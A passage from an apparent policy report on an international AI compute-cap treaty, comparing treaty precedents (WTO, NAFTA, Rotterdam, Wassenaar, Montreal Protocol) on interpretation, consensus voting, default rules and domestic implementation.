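Ministers adopted the agreement without settling the harder question of subsidies that help build oversized fleets, and they added a termination clause to keep pressure on the talks. The agreement ends in September 2029, four years after its entry into force, unless members adopt "comprehensive disciplines" by then or the General Council decides otherwise. The South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025) points out that adopting the new rules would save the agreement even if no government had ratified them by then.

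Much of the disagreement is about thresholds. Some governments wanted countries that fish far from home to face stricter duties once they take 2 percent of the world's catch, while others wanted 4 percent. They also disagreed on whether to exempt developing countries that take less than 0.8 percent. Governments can work out which side of each threshold they fall on, so they are in effect negotiating over who has to comply. Defining the host group in an AI treaty would raise the same problem.

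The United States asked for a pause in the talks in September 2025. In March 2026 ministers promised to finish them by mid-2028, though Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026) quotes an expert who calls the prospects dim. Removing the termination clause would require an amendment. If the amendment took as long to enter into force as the original agreement did, members would have had to adopt it by June 2026 to be in time. If the talks fail, the realistic way to save the agreement is therefore a General Council decision to keep it in force, which needs no ratification because the clause provides for it.

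A termination clause mainly puts pressure on governments that value the first agreement. Governments that dislike it only have to wait for it to end. This is another reason not to let an AI cap expire automatically.

Compliance with reporting duties was also modest in the agreement's first year. By the end of October 2026, 28 members, apparently counting the EU as one, had submitted reports, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026).

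### Two rulings on what members had agreed

Members can also affect what a rule means without using their formal power to interpret it. In two 2012 cases, the Appellate Body treated a decision as a subsequent agreement on a rule's meaning, as the International Court of Justice did with the 1.5°C decisions.

The first case, *US – Clove Cigarettes*, concerned an American ban on flavoured cigarettes other than menthol. Indonesia, a large producer of clove cigarettes, complained among other things that the ban had come too quickly. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires countries to leave a "reasonable interval" between publishing a product rule and bringing it into force. The American ban took effect three months after the president signed it.

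The agreement does not say how long a reasonable interval is, but ministers decided at Doha in 2001 that it normally means at least six months, unless waiting that long would make the rule ineffective. The Appellate Body held that this decision was not a formal interpretation, because the Council for Trade in Goods had not recommended it. It still considered the decision a subsequent agreement, so it used six months as the normal minimum. The United States lost on this point because it had not shown that waiting six months would have defeated the purpose of the ban.

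In *US – Tuna II*, Mexico challenged the American rules for labelling tuna as "dolphin-safe". It argued that the United States should have used the definition from a regional dolphin-protection agreement, because WTO members must generally base product rules on relevant international standards. A standard qualifies only if it comes from a body open to all WTO members. In 2000, the WTO committee on technical barriers adopted principles on how such bodies should work, including what it means to be open.

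The Appellate Body treated the committee's decision as a subsequent agreement. New countries could join the dolphin agreement only by invitation, and the existing parties had to agree on each invitation by consensus. Mexico could not prove that this was just a formality. The dolphin agreement therefore failed the test of openness, and its definition did not count as an international standard. (Mexico won other parts of the case.)

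Members adopted both decisions by consensus after the WTO agreements, in bodies where every member had a seat. Each decision addressed the meaning of particular words in the treaty. In the tuna case, the Appellate Body added that a decision's weight depends on how specifically it deals with the term in dispute. The participants' rank mattered less, since ministers had adopted one decision and a committee of officials the other.

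These rulings are encouraging for an AI conference that wants to put a number on a vague duty. Suppose a treaty requires developers to allow "reasonable time" for safety tests before releasing a model, and the conference agrees that this normally means at least 90 days. A company that waits 30 days has probably not complied, unless its government can justify the shorter period. The cigarette ruling supports this reading much more directly than the climate opinion does, because it applied an agreed number to one country's conduct.

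But the rulings also create a risk for governments that send technical staff to a committee and assume it only gives advice. Ten years before the tuna ruling, a WTO panel had treated the same committee decision as little more than a statement of preference. An AI treaty could avoid this risk by stating that a committee's text affects the treaty's meaning only if the conference endorses it for that purpose.

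### When three trade ministers reinterpreted NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) gave its Free Trade Commission, made up of the trade ministers of Canada, Mexico and the United States, explicit power to settle what the treaty meant. NAFTA also let foreign investors sue governments before arbitrators, who had to follow the commission's interpretations.

Article 1105 entitled investors to "treatment in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001, arbitrators in a case brought by the American timber company Pope & Talbot against Canada read this as requiring fairness in addition to what international law already required. All three governments faced claims of this kind. On 31 July 2001, the commission declared that the article required only the minimum standard in customary international law.

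The arbitrators in Pope & Talbot still had to decide on compensation. They wrote in 2002 that if they had to choose, they would call the commission's text an amendment rather than an interpretation. NAFTA had a separate procedure for amendments, which required each country to complete its own legal steps. The arbitrators avoided a direct conflict with the commission by finding that Canada had breached even the text's narrower standard. Other investors complained that the governments had changed the law to help themselves as defendants.

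Other tribunals were more sympathetic to the governments. In *ADF v. United States* (2003), the arbitrators thought no one had more authority to say what a treaty means than all the states that had made it. This argument is strong because none of the three governments was bound against its will, but it does not fully answer the complaint about amendment. Legislatures had approved NAFTA with an amendment procedure, and ministers could bypass it by calling a change an interpretation. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 nevertheless kept the commission's power.

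A similar commission would suit an AI treaty between a few major powers, since each could veto an interpretation it disliked. The treaty could limit abuse by requiring the commission to publish its reasons and by applying new interpretations only to training runs that start afterwards. Otherwise two governments could agree to excuse a breach that a tribunal was already examining.

### Standards from outside bodies

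Trade rules also rely on standards that the WTO did not write. Its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names three outside bodies, including the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body run by two UN agencies. Members must base their measures on these bodies' standards where they exist. A measure that conforms to the standards is presumed to comply with WTO law. A government may adopt a stricter measure if it has a scientific justification.

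A Codex standard is voluntary by itself, but the WTO agreement gives it legal effect by referring to it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Codex can adopt a standard without unanimous support. In 2012 it voted 69 to 67 to set maximum residues for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, including a limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram for muscle meat. The EU had opposed the standard and kept its ban on the drug. If another member had brought a case, the EU would have had to defend the ban with scientific evidence.

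*EC – Sardines*, decided in 2002, dealt directly with consensus. European law allowed only the species *Sardina pilchardus* to be sold as preserved sardines. A Codex standard let producers use the name for other species if they added a description, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exports a related fish, argued that the European rule should have followed the standard.

The EU replied that a standard counts only if the body that wrote it adopted it by consensus. The Appellate Body disagreed because an explanatory note in the agreement on technical barriers states that the agreement also covers documents "not based on consensus". Peru still had to show that the Codex standard was an effective and appropriate way to protect consumers from confusion. It succeeded, and the EU changed its rule the following year.

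The Codex majority vote mattered for Europe because WTO members had agreed by treaty to give weight to international standards, with room for exceptions. The vote did not itself impose a law on Europe. But this arrangement makes technical work more political, because governments have a good reason to fight over a residue limit in Codex if losing the vote weakens their position in a later trade dispute.

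### Could an AI treaty refer to an evaluation standard?

An AI treaty could refer to a technical body's tests in much the same way, but it would first need a suitable body. ISO, which publishes industrial standards, has one for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how a company organises its oversight and sets no limit on what a model can do. The network of AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2024 is more relevant, but it began with nine countries and the EU, and without China. If an AI treaty required standards from a body open to all parties, as the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade does, the network would probably not qualify, because it admits members by invitation.

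The form of the reference matters even more. Suppose a technical body recommends a safety review for any model that completes at least five of 20 simulated attacks on computer networks. One party requires a review only for models that complete at least ten. A model completes seven, so the party lets the developer release it without a review.

| Wording in the treaty | Has the party breached the treaty? |
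|---|---|
| Parties shall apply the current standard | Yes |
| Parties shall base their rules on the standard, unless it is ineffective or inappropriate | Probably, if the complaining party shows that the standard suits the purpose |
| Tribunals shall presume that a party following the standard complies | Not automatically; the party loses the presumption, and the tribunal judges its limit under the general duty |
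| Parties shall apply version 3, or a later version that the conference adopts | Yes, if version 3 has the limit of five |

If the body changes its recommendation from five attacks to three, the first wording puts every party with a limit of five in breach the next day, although no government has agreed to the new figure. Under the third wording, those parties lose only the benefit of the presumption. The fourth protects them until the conference approves the change.

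To use the food safety rules, an AI treaty would also have to change which governments they restrain. WTO law mainly restrains governments that are too strict, because strict rules can block trade. A government that loses a vote in Codex can keep its stricter limit if it has evidence to support it. An AI treaty would mainly restrain governments that are too lax, so a government that loses a vote in the technical body would have to tighten its rules. Governments should therefore always be free to set stricter rules, but they should have to justify any weaker test by showing that it catches the same dangerous models.

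That would be difficult to show. Codex can publish its residue limits, and laboratories in different countries can measure the same piece of meat, but AI evaluators have to keep their questions secret, and their results vary with the testing conditions. An open body could publish the method, the testing conditions and the threshold, and leave the questions to a few laboratories that several governments trust. But governments outside that group would have less reason to accept a result that went against them.

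For safety reviews, a treaty can sensibly presume that a government complies if it follows an outside standard, because this rewards governments for using the latest tests without letting the evaluators change the law. For a prohibition, the treaty should name a specific version of the standard and leave any update to the conference, as the Katowice rules do for greenhouse gas weights.

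## Deciding by consensus, and what to do when it fails

A conference that has to approve each new cap or test version needs a way to decide, and many conferences can decide only by consensus. A single formal objection should stop a decision, but the chair announces whether there is consensus, and chairs have sometimes announced it while a delegation was trying to object.

### What happens in the room

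At UN climate conferences, the president presents a draft decision to the full meeting, bangs a gavel and says "I hear no objections, it is so decided". A delegation that wants to block the decision must raise its nameplate and object before the gavel falls. A government that dislikes the text but will accept it may put a reservation on the record, which does not prevent adoption.

The climate talks use consensus because governments never agreed on a voting rule (Depledge, 2024, *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*). The 1992 climate convention left the rules of procedure to the first conference, which had to adopt them by consensus. A draft rule allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters opposed it, advised by industry lobbyists who passed them notes during meetings. The United States and France wanted consensus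 for financial decisions because recipients outnumber donors and could outvote them. Governments have applied the draft rules ever since, except the one on voting.

They have not defined consensus either, and chairs have treated objections very differently.

| Meeting | Who objected or asked to speak | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries | The conference did not formally adopt the Copenhagen Accord |
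| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | The president overruled the objection |
| Doha, 2012 | Russia, with support from Belarus and Ukraine | The president adopted the amendment without letting Russia speak |
| Paris, 2015 | Nicaragua | The president declared the Paris Agreement adopted without acknowledging the request |
| Katowice, 2018 | Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States | The conference did not "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming |
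| Glasgow, 2021 | Mainly China, India and South Africa | The conference changed a "phaseout" of coal to a "phase down" |

The number of objectors explains little, since three countries lost at Doha and three won at Katowice. Which countries object may matter more. No chair in these cases overruled the United States or China. At Cancún, the conference president, Patricia Espinosa, told Bolivia that consensus "does not mean unanimity" and that one delegation had no right of veto. A chair would find it much harder to say that to the United States or China.

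The Kyoto Protocol allows a three-quarters vote on amendments, so the president at Doha could have called one instead of relying on consensus. Proceeding over Russia's objection also had fairly little legal effect on Russia, because the Doha Amendment bound only the parties that accepted it. Russia still retaliated in June 2013 by demanding a review of how the climate talks make decisions, and the dispute paralysed one of the conference's subsidiary bodies for a whole session.

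The stakes would be higher if the conference could set a binding AI cap. If the chair declared a cap of 10^24 FLOP adopted while the American delegation was objecting, the other parties would consider the United States bound, and the United States would reply that there had been no decision. The treaty can prevent this with two sentences: "The chair shall ask whether any party objects. Consensus exists only if no party present states a formal objection before the chair declares the decision adopted."

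The drafters should also limit appeals against the chair's rulings. Under the climate rules, a simple majority can settle such an appeal on a point of order. If an AI treaty copied that rule without an exception, 31 of 60 parties could uphold a ruling that there was consensus despite five objections. A consensus rule would then protect the five objectors less than a three-quarters vote would.

### Ten attempts to list chrysotile asbestos

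The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 covers trade in dangerous chemicals. It does not ban them, but an exporting country must respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept a chemical listed in Annex III. Adding a chemical to the annex requires consensus, and a few governments have blocked the same addition for almost twenty years.

The Rotterdam Convention's scientific committee recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, in 2005. A year later the parties agreed that it met all the criteria, but they could not agree to list it. The convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* page shows that nine meetings considered the listing between 2006 and 2023. The tenth attempt failed in May 2025, when six of the 167 parties objected and the conference deferred the matter to its next meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

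The countries objecting to the listing of chrysotile asbestos have changed over the years. Insurance Journal (2011) named Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam. *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* (The Irish Times, 2013) named seven countries, including Russia, India and Zimbabwe but not Canada. *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile", 2019), published by supporters of the asbestos industry, named ten, but Ukraine and Vietnam were no longer among them. These changes did not help the supporters of listing, because one objection was enough to block it and Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan were on all three lists.

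Perhaps surprisingly, governments fight hard over a duty to share information. Some fear that a listing works like a ban in practice, because the UN's food agency treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous and private certifiers may refuse crops grown with them. Other parties cite a study that found no conclusive evidence of an effect on prices or trade. An AI threshold that only triggered a report could meet the same resistance if investors or insurers treated every reported model as dangerous.

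Conferences sometimes reach consensus after repeated failures. The Rotterdam Convention's draft report (2025) records that the conference listed carbosulfan that year, after failing to agree on the pesticide at four earlier meetings. The conference also listed certain products containing the pesticide fenthion. Earth Negotiations Bulletin points out that countries that used these pesticides had blocked their listing, while mostly producer countries are blocking the eight chemicals that remain. Producers lose sales when a chemical is listed, whereas users can switch to an alternative. The countries where the leading AI developers are based are more like the producers.

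At a fortnight of meetings in Geneva, the parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed to eliminate one of the eight, the pesticide chlorpyrifos, with a long list of temporary exemptions. Days later, at the same meetings, the Rotterdam conference could not agree even to share information about it. The Stockholm Convention allows a three-quarters vote on such listings and lets a party opt out, so an objector there has less power to block a listing and less to fear from one. The voting rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two treaties have slightly different members and some delegates thought the Rotterdam listing would duplicate controls that already worked.

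Governments have tried several times to change the rule. In 2016 twelve African countries proposed amending the article on annexes to allow a three-quarters vote when consensus fails, but they withdrew the proposal in 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*. Switzerland, Australia and Mali then proposed a new annex for chemicals that the conference had failed to list. Three quarters of the parties would have had to ratify the change, and it would have bound only those that did, according to the sponsors' brochure for the Rotterdam Convention (2023), so the countries that export asbestos could have stayed out.

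Even this modest proposal failed. On the last day of the 2023 conference, Russia twice appealed against holding a vote, and the parties rejected each appeal by secret ballot, which took several hours. The proposal then needed 99 of 132 votes to pass. It received 92, or 70 percent, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023) reports. The United States, an observer rather than a party, had spoken against the proposal and warned of "a troubling precedent", according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *UN Convention Defiled*.

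In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed the opposite reform, under which the conference would drop any item left unfinished after three ordinary meetings. This rule would have rewarded countries for blocking a decision long enough, and Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal.

Opponents can also obstruct a vote that the rules allow. At the 2025 meetings, a dispute over Eastern European candidates for the treaties' committees was to be settled by a vote on the last day. Russia asked for a secret ballot and a check on attendance, and too few delegations were present for the vote to take place. An AI conference should therefore schedule contested votes early in the meeting, or let governments vote in writing afterwards.

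### How the Wassenaar Arrangement revises computer limits

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest precedent for revising a compute limit by consensus. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes it as the successor to COCOM, the Western export control body of the Cold War. The arrangement's 42 participating states include the United States and Russia, but not China. They agree by consensus on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, then control exports of these items under their own laws. The arrangement is not a treaty, so no state has a treaty obligation to adopt a new figure.

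One entry on the list sets a limit on how fast a computer can calculate, above which exporters generally need a licence. An AI cap would instead limit the total computation in a training run. For many years, computer speed was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). American rules controlled computers above 260 MTOPS until 1998 and above 2,000 MTOPS after that. In 2002 the United States raised one of its limits from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS to match the internationally agreed level, according to the Federal Register (2002).

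By then the unit had become a problem. The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains why in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula was hard to calculate, and it gave credit for operations on short numbers, which could make a machine look up to twice as capable at scientific work as it was. It also failed to distinguish specialised supercomputers from clusters of cheap processors. Experts had suggested alternatives since 1999, including counting processors.

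In April 2005 the United States proposed a new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance. It counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more and multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors, the kind in specialised supercomputers, or by 0.3 for others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT); a teraflop is a trillion operations a second. In December the participating states agreed on a limit of 0.75 WT. An ordinary cluster reaches that limit at 2.5 teraflops (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75), and a vector machine at about 0.83.

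American officials also had to convert several limits in their national rules to the new unit. They looked for a chip at the old limit, applied the new formula to it and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 processor, became 0.00001 WT. Using known models to convert an AI threshold would be harder, because a chip's speed is much easier to calculate than a model's abilities.

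The new rules took effect in the United States in April 2006, a year after the proposal. The participating states raised the limit again in 2009, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and in 2011, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). They raised it once more in 2013 and changed it in 2015. The limit later stood at 29 WT, almost 39 times the 2005 figure.

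This is a good record for a consensus body, but the changes were easy to accept because they relaxed the controls. Without them, exporters would have needed licences for increasingly ordinary computers. The level of 0.75 WT also reflected the fast clusters China had already built from commodity parts, since a stricter limit would have hurt sellers without stopping buyers. An AI conference would mostly have to tighten its cap, against the wishes of governments with large AI industries.

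The unit is also now a poor measure of AI chips. Ignoring short numbers made sense in 2005, because the machines that worried officials did scientific calculations on long ones. AI developers now train models largely on short numbers. An H100 chip performs about 30 to 60 times as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones, so a limit in WT excludes most of what makes the chip useful for AI. Governments have had to write separate controls for AI chips.

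Participating states have often failed to reach consensus on adding new items to the list. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and security, reports that Russia vetoed several additions in 2025, although smaller updates continued. In 2024 EU ministers had already promised to work on putting controls that Russia had blocked into EU law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, chip-making equipment and advanced computing circuits, among other items, to the EU's own list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

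The United States and its allies have also discussed continuing without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one", according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Governments can bypass the veto fairly easily because the arrangement never bound them. A control on the EU's own list has the same force in Europe as one Russia has approved, and the EU can restrict its own exports without Russia's help. With an AI cap, however, the state that blocks the decision may be the one whose companies the others want to restrict.

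### Five alternatives to consensus

*Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* (Meyer, 2014) argues that governments make larger concessions under consensus because they know that nobody can exclude them from later decisions. For example, a country that accepts inspections now in return for access to chips later can block the next decision if the chips do not arrive. But Meyer notes that consensus also gives influence to states that never intend to be bound. In 2010 the members of the International Criminal Court negotiated rules on the crime of aggression by consensus, and some governments obtained weaker rules that they probably did not plan to ratify. Meyer doubts that the benefits of consensus often justify letting one state block a decision.

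Suppose the United States and China oppose lowering the hypothetical AI treaty's cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. They have 40 and 12 percent, respectively, of the parties' AI computing capacity (invented shares). Three smaller host countries with another 8 percent also oppose the cut. Under consensus, any of the five could block it alone. If all 60 parties vote, the alternatives would change this as follows.

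| Procedure when consensus fails | What the United States and China could block | Risk that one of them leaves after losing |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters vote, one vote per party | Nothing, even together, without 14 more votes | High |
| Consensus minus one | Any cut, together or with one ally each | Low, because they would rarely lose |
| Three quarters of votes, weighted by computing capacity | The United States, any cut alone; China, only with more than 13 percent from others | Low for the United States, higher for China |
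| Small council with vetoes for both | Any cut, each alone | Very low, but other parties may leave |
| Scheduled cuts, unless three quarters vote to stop them | Nothing, without 43 other votes | High once the cap affects their companies, and they may refuse to join |

The entries on withdrawal are guesses, because the members of a treaty have not yet outvoted a major power on AI, and neither the United States nor China has said what voting rule it would accept. The main reason for either to stay would again be the treaty's limits on its rival. If the United States left, for example, China would probably not keep its own companies below the cap for long. If both lost the same vote, they could leave together and agree on a higher cap between themselves.

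A last-resort vote requiring a three-quarters majority would have ended the asbestos deadlock, because six votes against can defeat a motion only if fewer than 18 parties vote in favour. But in an AI treaty, such a vote would let countries without data centres outvote those that host them. Adding a requirement for a majority of the hosts, similar to the Montreal Protocol's double majority, would reduce that risk. The United States and China could then block a cut only if at least two of the other six hosts joined them, and in this example three would.

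European governments adopted consensus minus one in 1992 for serious violations of their shared commitments, and used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia from their security conference. The procedure overcomes a lone objector, such as Bolivia at Cancún, but it would not have helped against the six countries that blocked the listing of chrysotile in 2025. In an AI treaty, it would mainly take the veto away from countries without allies, because a major power could still block a decision if it persuaded one small ally to object as well.

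The International Monetary Fund uses weighted votes. Its major decisions need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has a little over 16 percent, so it can block them alone. In an AI treaty, weighting votes by computing capacity would reward governments for building more data centres, even though the treaty is meant to limit training. China might also object to a rule that gave the United States a veto but not China.

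Vetoes on a small council, like those of the UN Security Council's five permanent members, would be easiest for the two powers to accept (the MIRI draft has a council built around them). A council could also meet within days. But it would work only while both powers wanted the same thing, and the other 58 parties would be accepting limits that two governments could keep as loose as they liked.

Trade law has a strong version of the automatic procedure. The WTO adopts a panel's ruling in a dispute unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the losing government no longer has a veto. But appointing judges to the Appellate Body still required consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear appeals.

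A state that can no longer block an AI cap directly could still veto other decisions that the cap depends on. If the conference appoints the Technical Panel or approves its budget by consensus, one government can prevent the assessment that every new cap requires. The treaty should therefore keep panel members in office until the conference replaces them, and continue the previous year's budget if the conference does not agree on a new one.

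### The number that applies when nobody agrees

Under consensus, a government that prefers the existing threshold can keep it by refusing any change. The treaty's default therefore determines which side has to make concessions. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year and the treaty starts with a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the position after three years without agreement would be as follows.

| Default in the treaty | Cap after three years | Who has to win the others over |
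|---|---|---|
| The cap stays until everyone agrees to change it | 10^25 FLOP, enough for a model that originally took 2.7 × 10^26 | Supporters of a lower cap |
| The cap ends unless everyone agrees to renew it | None | Supporters of any cap |
| The cap falls by a factor of three each year unless everyone agrees to stop it | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | Opponents of a lower cap |

A fixed cap becomes looser in effect every year without the five objectors asking, so the supporters would have to offer them something, such as more time or access to chips, to get it lowered. If the cap were a falling one, the objectors would have to make the offer, perhaps by accepting more inspections in return for a year's pause in the reductions.

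Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaving the computer limit unchanged made it stricter in practice, whereas leaving an AI cap unchanged would make it looser. Most governments wanted to avoid a stricter computer limit, so Wassenaar's record is no reason to expect consensus to keep an AI cap up to date.

If a single party can insist on the next cut, however, a country with no AI industry could demand payment for agreeing to a pause that everyone else considers sensible. It would therefore be better to let a large majority stop a scheduled cut than to require consensus. The cap could also be scheduled to fall more slowly than the expected rate of progress. If it halved each year, it would be 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. With progress at 3x a year, it would then be about 3.4 times too high, compared with 27 times for a fixed cap.

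Changing the default can also move the dispute to an earlier stage. If the Rotterdam Convention automatically listed a chemical once the parties agreed that it met the criteria, chrysotile would have been listed since 2006, unless its defenders had refused to agree that it met them. In 2025 Russia denied that chlorpyrifos met the criteria, and several Latin American countries denied that paraquat did. Tying an AI cap to measured algorithmic progress would likewise move the dispute to how progress is measured and who sits on the Technical Panel.

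### Different rules for tightening and loosening

A treaty can set a higher majority for raising the cap than for lowering it, instead of requiring an amendment for an increase. If a cut needs 45 of the 60 votes and an increase needs 54, the 45 supporters can adopt 10^24 over the objections of the five, and any seven parties can later block a return to 10^25. This rule favours caution, as does keeping the lower cap in force during a dispute.

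This rule is meant to encourage cuts but could produce fewer of them, because a minister who would accept 10^24 FLOP for a trial year may vote against it if seven countries could make it permanent. The treaty could reduce this fear by letting the conference restore the previous figure within 18 months, with the same majority needed to lower it. After that, the harder rule would apply.

Governments with large AI industries would probably prefer the reverse, requiring consensus to lower a threshold but only a simple majority to raise it. That would be a poor rule for a prohibition, but it is easier to defend for a reporting threshold. As computation becomes cheaper, a fixed reporting threshold covers more small developers, and if the conference could not raise it quickly, inspectors might receive more reports on harmless models than they could handle.

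Both versions require the parties to know whether a change tightens or loosens the limit, and a new formula can do both at once. The 2005 switch to weighted teraflops treated vector machines more strictly than ordinary clusters. Similarly, if an AI conference raised its cap from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP but started counting the computation used to generate training data, the limit would loosen for developers who generate little data and could tighten for those who generate a lot.

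| Training run | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, no generated data | Prohibited | Allowed |
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP, plus 1.5 × 10^25 to generate data | Allowed | Prohibited |

Supporters could present this change as a tightening and adopt it with 45 votes, although it allows some runs that the old cap prohibited. A safer rule would require 54 votes for any change that permits a previously prohibited run. If the conference has only 45 votes, it can still add the new formula as a second limit, so that developers must comply with both limits.

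## Making a later decision count in national law

Suppose the conference lowers the AI treaty's cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP by an undisputed vote. After the new cap takes effect, a government lets one of its companies train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The government has broken the treaty, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it cannot excuse itself by pointing out that its own law still allows 10^25. But the company may not have broken any law, and the government's prosecutors can enforce only the limit in national law. Treaties bind states, which pass their duties on to companies through national law, as Russell LaMotte explains in Martella and Grosko's handbook.

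Under some constitutions, treaty provisions and decisions of international bodies can bind companies without new legislation. In the Netherlands, they can do so once the government has published them, if their content is suitable for direct application. In Canada, a treaty does not bind companies until a legislature passes a law to implement it. For an AI cap, the laws of the United States and China matter most, because the leading developers are based there.

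### The methyl bromide case

The leading American ruling on conference decisions is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears most challenges to national environmental rules.

Methyl bromide is a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting, and it damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used the adjustment procedure to end its production and consumption in developed countries by 2005. The Protocol allows exemptions for "critical uses" on which the parties agree. In March 2004 they agreed by consensus that the United States could use 8,942 tonnes in 2005. American companies could produce or import 7,659 tonnes of this and had to take the other 1,283 tonnes from existing stocks.

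The decision also stated that each party "should ensure" that it applied criteria from 1997. Under those criteria, a government should allow new production only if stocks are insufficient, and only after all feasible steps to reduce use. EPA's rule of December 2004 allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new production, although the stocks were apparently at least as large as the year's critical uses. The rule also let other users draw on the stocks.

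The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental organisation, sued EPA. The Clean Air Act let EPA grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". NRDC argued that the Protocol authorised the conference to define the exemptions, so the conference's decisions limited EPA's power. EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed tonnages and that the rest of the text was only an exhortation.

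The court ruled for EPA in August 2006, holding that the decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. Judge Randolph reasoned that if they were law, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. To avoid deciding whether Congress could do either, the court read the Protocol and the statute as creating a continuing political commitment.

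Randolph imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think that American law had changed. The comparison is a little unfair to NRDC, because his treaty does not mention speed limits, whereas the Protocol expressly provides for the parties to agree on critical uses.

The court accepted that a conference decision can help to interpret an ambiguous term. But the Protocol gave no details about the exemptions, so the decisions filled gaps rather than interpreting existing terms. Under the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, however, such a gap allows a decision to bind states. An AI treaty that left the cap for the conference to set could therefore create a firm duty for the United States under international law that American courts could not enforce.

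Judge Edwards agreed with the result but called the holding "precise and limited". He compared the case with a 1975 ruling on passengers injured in a terrorist attack before boarding a flight. That court had used a later agreement among airlines to decide what "embarking" meant in a treaty on air travel. On his approach, if an AI treaty used the phrase "catastrophic risk", a later decision that training above 10^25 FLOP poses such a risk could influence an American court, but a decision that created a new cap could not.

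NRDC also had difficulty getting into court. In March 2006 the same judges had dismissed the case because the risk to NRDC's members was too small, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). They changed their minds after EPA's expert explained that lifetime risk was a better measure than annual risk. Under the rule, each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer was about 1 in 129,000 to 1 in 200,000, so two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would get it. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A campaign group that sued to enforce an AI cap might therefore lose before any judge considered the treaty.

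The ruling seems to have stood. In January 2008 the court rejected a challenge to a later methyl bromide rule, according to Wiley Rein (2008), the law firm that represented the chemical industry.

### Why an adjustment may fare better

NRDC and EPA agreed that the decisions on exemptions were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on adjustments. The Clean Air Act treats adjustments much more favourably than such decisions. Its ozone provisions, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2015), define the Montreal Protocol as "including adjustments adopted by Parties thereto and amendments that have entered into force". They also require EPA to issue stricter rules if a change to the Protocol requires faster cuts than the statute does.

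The Senate consented to a treaty with an adjustment clause, and Congress provided for adjustments in the statute. EPA publishes a draft rule, takes comments and issues the final rule that binds companies. The parties accelerated the HCFC phase-out in September 2007, and EPA issued its rules for the 2010 cut in December 2009, about two weeks before the cut took effect.

This does not remove the constitutional doubt entirely. If EPA has to adopt whatever the conference decides, critics can still argue that the conference makes the law and the agency only copies it. American courts generally let Congress delegate power if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy fund that a private company helps to run, partly because a federal agency makes the final decisions. A treaty conference is not subordinate to any American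 agency, so the comparison supports an AI statute only if the agency has a real decision to make. Congress could require the agency to confirm that a new cap lies between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP and that the conference followed the treaty's procedure. A court would find this arrangement easier to accept than automatic adoption, although the agency would put the United States in breach of the treaty if it refused a cap without good reason.

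Congress can also stop domestic law from following later changes to a treaty. In 1998 it ordered EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule "not more stringent than" the Montreal Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October that year. If the parties had later brought the end date forward, EPA could not have relied on that provision to follow them. If an AI treaty lowered its cap from 10^25 to 10^24, the wording of the AI statute would also affect whether US law followed.

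| Wording of the national statute | Effect on companies when the treaty cap falls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "No training run may exceed 10^25 FLOP" | None until the legislature changes the number | Delay |
| "No run may exceed the treaty's cap as of 1 January 2027" | None until the legislature changes the date | The law appears to follow the treaty but does not |
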